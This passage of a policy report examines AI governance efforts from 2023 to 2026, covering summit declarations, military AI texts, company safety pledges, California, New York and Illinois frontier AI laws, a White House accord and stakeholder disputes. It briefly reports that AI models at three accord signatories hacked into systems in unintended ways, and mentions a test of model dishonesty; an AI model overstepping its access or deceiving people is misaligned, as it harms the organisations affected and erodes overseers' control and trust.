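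The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarises the discussion, ends with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. It gives an email address for people working on them. The leaders' statement in Paris contained no thresholds. A year later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) noted that nobody had published a universally accepted set of thresholds.

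### Paris, New Delhi and the missing signatures

France renamed its event the AI Action Summit and shifted the emphasis from safety to adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks were held in hotels around the city. The series has no permanent secretariat, so a new host can drop its predecessor's unfinished work. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published in 2026 but written before the Paris summit, warned that the series' focus might drift.

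AI researcher Stuart Russell called the draft Paris declaration's silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. But a commentary on eTrade for all called the summit a success because it moved attention from AI risk towards innovation and the public good.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The US government gave no official reason, but Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* mentioned reports that the US had concerns about wording said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the United States wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", the Law Gazette reported.

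Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

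Britain's explanation for refusing the Paris text looks weaker after the New Delhi summit. Ninety countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, endorsed that summit's declaration, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, sets no thresholds and barely covers national security (AI Impact Summit, 2026). If Britain refused the Paris text because it wanted more practical detail, it should have refused this one too. It may have lowered its standards or preferred to side with the United States both times.

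Despite the US signature, Trump White House official Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Companies also made "frontier AI commitments" there, but TIME reported that these did not openly mention the earlier summits' efforts.

No government seems to have publicly withdrawn from the Seoul promise. It had a single target date, and once that passed, nobody was obliged to set another.

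### Did military AI texts lose support by becoming specific?

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each of its three summits produced a non-binding text:

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries attending | More than 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Countries endorsing | About 60 | About 60 | 35 at first, later 45 |
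| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Examples of what the text asks for | Keep humans responsible; share good practice; develop national frameworks | Develop legal review procedures; discuss testing; keep human control over nuclear weapons use | Conduct legal reviews; keep audit trails; train personnel before operational use |

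The 2023 and 2024 figures come mainly from Hoekstra's *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the 45 countries.

The texts from the REAIM summits became more specific between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 Call to Action stresses the need for continued discussion. The 2024 Blueprint for Action encourages states to develop procedures for legal review, and the 2026 Pathways to Action asks them to conduct the reviews. Pathways to Action also asks states to maintain ways of reporting incidents and encourages them to appoint a national official for responsible military AI.

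But the 2026 text has no deadlines, test thresholds or outside inspections, and it lets states share information only "where consistent with national security". Its clause on legal reviews was also not new to many countries, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review new weapons.

Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, nevertheless thought the wording had put off some governments because they were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies (Reuters, in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not.

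Other delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar argument in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, and note that the US and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in 2024.

Politics explains the US refusal better than the wording does. In 2024 the Biden administration endorsed a text with a clause on human control over nuclear weapons. The 2026 text left that clause out, which should have made it easier for a nuclear power to accept, but the Trump administration still refused. Ten countries joined after the summit, so the wording did not permanently deter everyone who hesitated.

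The New Delhi declaration suggests that wording mattered too. The United States and China both endorsed it two weeks after declining to endorse the military text, so poor relations did not stop them from signing the same document when it required almost nothing of them. The comparison is imperfect because the New Delhi text concerned civilian AI and had a different host.

The earlier military summits offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. About three-quarters of the countries attending endorsed the 2023 text, compared with just under two-thirds for the more detailed 2024 text, so the share was already falling before Trump returned to office. The most likely explanation for the larger fall in 2026 is that uncertainty about how Washington would react made governments less willing to accept even modest specifics.

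### Direct talks between the United States and China

In May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

China had declined to sign the military summit's Blueprint two months earlier, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The presidents' statement was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Blueprint called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Blueprint could therefore apply to software that analyses radar data for signs of an incoming missile, which the presidents' statement probably would not cover as long as a human gave the final order. China may have refused the Blueprint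 for some other reason, but the difference shows that similar principles can vary widely in scope. The presidents' statement also included no way to verify compliance.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert discussion whose participants said that distrust between the US and Chinese governments was still limiting cooperation in July 2026. They expected little of substance from the next UN General Assembly unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving AI models that anyone can download.

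### A UN forum with nothing to negotiate

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance does not negotiate, so it avoids having to agree on details. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 as an annual two-day meeting where governments, companies, academics and civil society can exchange views. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. They wanted the Dialogue to work towards a "roadmap" with annexes that governments could negotiate, including a common framework for testing the most advanced models.

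The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN members. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. So the participants disagreed about priorities before they got to any details.

A 40-member scientific panel presented its first report at the session. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Some experts in the later discussion saw the meeting as a real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate beyond that.

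Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Others at the Geneva meetings promoted technical standards as more practical, though Europe's experience with its AI Act suggests that standards can be slow too.

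China is building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish it, but speakers in the expert discussion saw no clear commitments.

### Institutes, testing and a shared report

Defenders of the summits point to what governments did alongside them. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the EU backed closer cooperation in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Ministers at the summit also planned to share datasets for testing, though only "as appropriate".

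The two institutes have survived changes of government, though under new names. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. These agreements are more specific than anything in the declarations because they name the parties and specify a stage for testing, but they are voluntary. Governments might also have created the institutes without a summit. The summits probably helped mainly by giving leaders a deadline for having something to announce.

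The international scientific report on AI safety has also lasted. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, received an interim version at Seoul, and had the first full edition before the Paris summit. Unlike the threshold promise, the project had a chair, a defined product and a deadline that governments took seriously. It also required less of them, because they could accept a summary of the evidence without taking on any obligations.

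The scientific report has influenced binding rules indirectly. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the expert discussion, the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, draw on the report. Participants also noticed the report's main risk categories in Chinese AI law. These are informal observations, and legislators might have chosen similar categories anyway. If the participants are right, though, the report has contributed more to enforceable rules than the summit declarations have.

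## Have companies' voluntary pledges become specific or binding?

Most of the pledges that leading AI companies have made at the White House and at summits since 2023 still have no definition of success and no penalty for breaking them. The exception is the pledge to publish a safety framework, which describes the severe risks a developer tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. California, New York and Illinois have since made this a legal requirement for the largest developers, though each company still decides most of what its framework says.

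### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

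*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator independently. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

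The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its detailed table, because Palantir has full marks in the table but is counted as zero in the abstract. On either count, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and on testing for dangerous abilities (35%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92% for watermarking and similar labels, is inflated because half the companies got the points despite making no audio or image models.

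Vague wording made several indicators hard to score. The companies had committed to "protecting children", for example, without saying from what. Meta earned that point for working with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, so a stricter reading would have produced lower scores.

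The scores may also be too low, because they measure what companies disclosed and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly for security reasons. The July signatories made the commitments for models more powerful than any then available, and the September signatories for models more powerful than their own best. Read literally, the commitments required very little of a company that never released a stronger model.

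The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show completion, assign duties according to each company's role, and require public reports, perhaps six months after signing.

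### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The pledge companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 matched part of that advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a framework explaining this before the Paris summit in February 2025.

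METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Its list included ten of the original 16 signatories, but not IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. xAI had published only a draft, which it promised to revise within three months but took six months to revise.

Ten of the 16 companies kept the Seoul promise, a fairly good result given that there was no penalty for breaking it. Companies did worse on an earlier pledge to let the British government test models before release. Four developers agreed to it around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, but by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Seoul promise called for something visible by a set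 date, so anyone could see which companies had missed it, whereas journalists had to learn about the testing access from people involved.

Most of the frameworks' thresholds are not measurable. Governments never produced the shared thresholds they had planned at Seoul, so each company wrote its own, usually in words rather than numbers. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, a model has "high" capability if it can give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI's staff decide how much help is meaningful.

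xAI did use numbers. Its August 2025 framework allowed release if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. An outsider can check that, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Like the 55 mph speed limit that fails to slow anyone down, the threshold is precise without being strict.

### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate these risks began before the Seoul summit. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

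- write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy;
- be able to shut the model down;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. Among other things, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

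Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, to advise on what to do instead.

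The experts published a draft of their report in March 2025, took comments, and finished it in June. They recommended more disclosure, independent checks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but took no position on any bill. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, also co-wrote the study that scored the White House commitments.

Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025, weeks after the experts reported, he added requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

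SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, update it yearly and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses its risk thresholds, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures unreleased model weights, which was the weakest item in the 2023 scores. A developer that substantially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

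The largest cut was the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The duties of care and shutdown were also cut. The July version of SB 53 still required annual outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

These changes cast some doubt on Newsom's stated reason for the veto. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 covers only very large models, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies from the main duties, so it does nothing about the small, dangerous models he had mentioned. The vetoed bill's duty of care and larger fines more likely explain why Newsom signed SB 53 but not the earlier bill. In Colorado, too, negotiators agreed on a law after removing its duty of care.

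### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
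| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 53 allows much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million, though only for a violation that caused harm or threatened public safety. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue line.

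New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

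An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework. If the company promised a biological weapons test before every major release and skipped one, the auditor can report a clear failure. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has little to measure against. Under all three laws, a company therefore takes on more legal risk by writing a precise framework than by writing a vague one.

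### Did the pledge cause the laws?

SB 1047 came three months before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge cannot have prompted it. The companies' own 2023 frameworks may have prompted it, because the bill's safety protocol resembled them. But the bill went well beyond anything the companies had promised, and several of them fought it.

The influence is easier to see in SB 53, because the provisions that survived were largely things the leading developers already did. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would formalise existing practice. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support it, since a voluntary framework puts the company that follows it at a disadvantage to rivals that are free to do less. A law that requires them all to publish a framework removes some of that disadvantage.

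The pledge probably supplied much of the law's wording and made it easier to accept, while the pressure to legislate came from elsewhere. Wiener had wanted a law since early 2024, and Newsom's experts gave the governor a version he could sign. Without the pledge, California might still have required some kind of safety plan, but large developers could have argued more convincingly that nobody knew how to write one.

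The pledge may also have limited what the law requires. At the Seoul summit, the companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so that promise can become enforceable if the company states it firmly in the framework. But the state sets no threshold of its own, and a company can revise its framework if it explains why. New York and California each considered a release ban that did not depend on the company's own rules, and each dropped it.

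### A test in progress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

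*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control in the two-page accord: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which had happened at three signatories.

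The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying on self-policing, that other critics objected to the broad language, and that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. But the accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

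The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on five dates, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The right-hand column shows what they have apparently not settled.

| Due | Commitment | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
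| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who counts as independent, when the audit must finish, and whether anyone will publish it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is, and whether all six companies will share it |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

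Adding dates within ten weeks is quick compared with the processes described so far, and the outside auditors are due a year before Illinois will require any. But these auditors may start a month before the companies have even their own minimum standards, whereas financial auditors work from published accounting rules. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company meets a low one.

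The commitments are also the same for all six companies, although Nvidia mainly sells chips and the others mainly build or use models. Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments for the same uniformity and for lacking public verification. The second criticism also applies here unless the companies choose to publish what the auditors find.

A company that misses a pledged deadline faces no set penalty, though the Federal Trade Commission might treat a plainly broken public promise as deception. Deception would be easier to show if the company had hired no auditor by 31 December than if it had hired one and given it very little to do.

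## Who loses influence when the details are drafted?

Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord that his own company then signed. Few processes let one party write the text so openly, but critics argue that companies shape the details in many of them. These critics blame breakdowns more on unequal power than on honest disagreement. Disputes in Washington, Brussels and New York partly support this view, although in New York the city government had the advantage, not companies.

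### Identifying strangers by name

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, announced talks on commercial face recognition. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the aim was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but regulators could enforce it against those that did.

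US talks on facial recognition standards broke down in June 2015 after 11 meetings totaling about 40 hours, CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* reports. Participants disagreed about consent, with privacy groups proposing that companies should generally ask people before using face recognition on them, with some exceptions. When industry participants did not agree, the groups offered a narrower rule, which also failed, according to Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*.

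The last disagreement was over whether people should be able to walk down a public street without unfamiliar companies tracking them and identifying them by name. The privacy groups wanted this protection, but said in a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) that they could not get agreement even in such an extreme case. All nine advocates who had taken part throughout then withdrew.

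Industry groups described the talks differently from the privacy groups that quit. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an e-commerce trade group, told CIO that participants had made a lot of progress and that every standard under negotiation would limit business in some way. An industry statement in AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) predicted consensus on transparency, notice, data security and some control over sharing. NTIA said it was disappointed and that many participants wanted to continue with the hardest topics.

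Some of the disagreement was probably sincere. In 2014 IBIA, the biometrics industry's trade association, circulated a draft containing the sentence "There is no anonymity if we choose to live in society." When civil liberties groups objected, IBIA's vice chairman, Walter Hamilton, answered that anonymity and privacy are different, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said a marketing company may know who he is, but that gives it no right to disturb his dinner. Someone who believes this has little reason to require consent before a camera recognises a face.

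The remaining participants finished in June 2016. Their text, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, is a set of general guidelines with no consent rule. If a shop identifies customers by name as they walk in so that it can target offers at them, the guidelines encourage it to put up a notice and to "consider" whether customers enrolled voluntarily. The guidelines do not apply if the shop scans the same faces to catch shoplifters.

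The trade association had supplied some of the final text's wording. IBIA (2014) had proposed letting "implementers and operators" decide what was appropriate. A fuller version of that sentence appeared in IBIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Biometric Use* (2015), which went to the first meeting after the walkout, and the final text repeats it almost word for word. The final text also has a footnote about "personal wellness data", apparently left over from a different document.

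Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* reports that Szabo praised the result as "rules of the road". The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) called it "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals".

EFF pointed out that Illinois and Texas already had a consent rule, so the idea was not obviously impractical. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine who left, said that companies such as Microsoft and Google were already more careful than the associations representing them. This may be because an association also has to satisfy its least careful members.

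The privacy groups had expertise but no way to make companies worse off for refusing. Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, argues that NTIA's talks struggled because so little federal privacy law and enforcement backed them. If so, the companies' main advantage was that they could do without a code.

### "Red lines" in Brussels

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI and write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, worked on a list of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The term was dropped from the guidelines, and members have given different accounts of why.

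In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger wrote that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable". Industry members and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. Ursula Pachl, who represented consumer organisations, told AlgorithmWatch for *No red lines* that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

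Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different problems. If one lobbyist got the term removed, the group was easy to capture. If many members and the chair wanted it removed, Metzinger may have been in the minority, though the Commission had chosen who sat in the group. Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side. Only a record of who asked for which change could settle the matter.

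The European Commission describes the guidelines, published in April 2019, as a "human-centric approach" with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They list "critical concerns" instead of red lines and no longer include a section on long-term risks. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated", but according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also thought the compromise was the best text on the subject in the world.

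The loss was not permanent. Within months the same group recommended banning mass scoring of individuals, and legislators later prohibited social scoring and several other practices in the AI Act, despite industry's influence over the advisory text.

Outsiders could not easily check the group members' interests. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence because these contained personal data. It also reports that Access Now, a digital rights organisation that sat in the group and criticised industry's influence there, itself takes money from technology companies.

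### New York's missing list

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City councillor, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials said this would be hard to implement and a security risk. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history of what followed, recounts how negotiators removed every disclosure requirement by December. The bill that passed only set up a task force to make recommendations.

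The task force, which included officials, academics and advocates, began by trying to define an "automated decision system". The law covered any computerised algorithm that helped someone make a decision, which might include a spreadsheet formula that adds up a column. Some members wanted a broad definition so that no important tool would be left out. Others feared that a broad one would distract the city from the systems that mattered and make any recommendations unworkable.

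Members from outside government also wanted to see the systems the city used. In April 2019, almost eleven months after the mayor appointed the task force, two of its members told the council that the city had not identified "even a single system". The city had cited privacy and security, but Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) replied in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* that nobody could weigh those concerns in the abstract. The city had offered two examples only the day before the hearing and gave no date for providing them. At the hearing, the chairs confirmed that the city did not plan to produce a list.

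The two disputes made each other worse. Some members argued that such a broad definition made it hard to decide which systems to show, but without real systems to examine, members could hardly test a narrower one.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its official report that November. Members had eventually reviewed four systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. They never agreed on a new definition, and instead proposed a central office that would decide which systems deserved most attention. Some wanted this office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the recommendations don't include those powers. To reach consensus, members sometimes chose "more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity". Those who preferred general wording thought too much detail would suggest more certainty than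 they had.

The chairs said they were proud of the result. Meredith Whittaker, a task force member who co-founded the AI Now Institute, said in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses* that the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

New York City's mayor created a post for an algorithms officer, which his successor cut in 2022. The city council did better by legislating. It required agencies to report each year on the systems they used, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). In November 2025 it unanimously passed bills to create an office that would review systems and publish a list of them, but an advocate complained that the bills set no specific audit criteria.

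### Present but not deciding

Access Now left another joint body, the Partnership on AI, in October 2020. Large technology companies had founded the Partnership in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and civil society. Access Now said the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now was also calling for a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, a position hard to reconcile with some members' businesses. Its resignation letter gives only one side, but it suggests that joining a forum may bring civil society groups little influence over the member companies.

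Civil society groups made similar complaints about the 2026 meetings. At the New Delhi summit they had more ways to take part than before, including working groups and official sessions, but the organisers kept them out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and executives. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan et al., 2026) describes a "participation paradox", in which governments increasingly invite civil society to speak but seldom let it help set the agenda or make decisions. Hickok, Mohan and their colleagues work for organisations that want more access, so they are not neutral, but the exclusion on that day is a matter of fact.

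In July, 180 people met in Geneva just after the UN's Global Dialogue. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 70 came from civil society and 17 from industry. Participants complained that multilateral bodies still did not explain how outside input shaped their decisions, and they called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide. The meeting had no rules to write, so the attendance figures are weak evidence of influence.

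### Staff, knowledge and time

Participants can quickly agree that people should control their data, but the clause that carries this out needs much closer reading. The 2016 face recognition guidelines encourage companies to let people control the sharing of their face data with an "unaffiliated third party" that doesn't already have it. The definition excludes companies under the same ownership and suppliers that help provide the product. A shop could therefore pass a customer's face data to a sister company without offering the customer any control. To change this, someone has to notice the gap, propose different wording and return to defend it.

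That work takes time. If each of the 40 hours of talks needed two more hours of reading and drafting, one lawyer would have spent 120 hours on them, or three working weeks. A trade association can divide the work among its members, while a charity with one technology lawyer has to drop other cases. EFF left partly because it no longer thought the talks were an effective use of its resources. Access Now warned that civil society would need extra resources, possibly including money, to help test the EU's ethics guidelines. New York's 20 task force members and chairs were all volunteers with other jobs, and the communities they most wanted to hear from often had more urgent concerns.

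Unequal resources may matter most in long technical processes. For example, critics have complained about industry's influence in Europe's AI standards committee and about company lobbying over the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

But a shortage of staff does not explain the three disputes well. Nine privacy organisations attended the face recognition talks for 16 months and made detailed proposals. Metzinger had outside help with drafting from Haggstrom, but their text did not make it into the final guidelines, according to Haggstrom's blog post (2019). New York's task force included prominent computer scientists. More staff would not have made companies accept a consent rule, won Metzinger more support or given the task force access to the city's files.

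### What the people who apply a rule know

Companies and agencies have facts that drafters need. In the IETF's talks on AI preferences, for example, a search company explained how search works, which helped the group avoid a rule that could have accidentally removed publishers from search results.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) note in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* that organisations often write guidance on responsible AI with little input from commercial developers, who then find it too abstract to apply. But through their own survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten follow-up interviews, they found that companies consult people about their products mainly for commercial reasons, such as customer value and legal compliance. This gives drafters reason to be careful with industry's advice.

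Drafters need companies' knowledge, which is a good reason to consult companies and make them share what they know, but not to let them block a rule. In New York, the outsiders were asking for the kind of practical detail that critics say abstract guidance lacks, and the city was withholding it.

The same test applies to the face recognition talks. IBIA argued that no single policy could suit every use of the technology. That might justify different rules for unlocking a phone and scanning a crowd, but it does not explain why industry participants could not name one situation in which a company should ask permission.

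### Evidence that would separate power from expertise

Records of each proposed change would be the most helpful evidence of whether companies influence the details mainly through knowledge or through power, if they showed who requested the change, why, and whether it stayed in the final text. If companies mainly contribute knowledge, some of their changes would make a rule clearer or even stricter, and independent engineers would accept their reasons after seeing the facts. If they mainly use power, their changes would nearly always weaken the rule, and would be adopted even after others had shown that the reasons were wrong.

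A foundation could test the effect of resources by paying for technical staff to represent civil society in some randomly chosen standards working groups, then comparing the texts with those from the other groups. If the funded groups produced noticeably different rules, unequal resources would be a strong explanation for the problem. If they did not, the more likely explanation would be honest disagreement or companies' ability to refuse terms without consequence.

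Sharing information earlier would test whether people disagree because they know different things. New York's members reviewed four systems and still disagreed about enforcement powers, which suggests that some of their disagreement was about values. But four systems are too few to show much, and members saw them only after spending most of a year arguing about definitions.

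## Do parties settle when failing to agree is costly?

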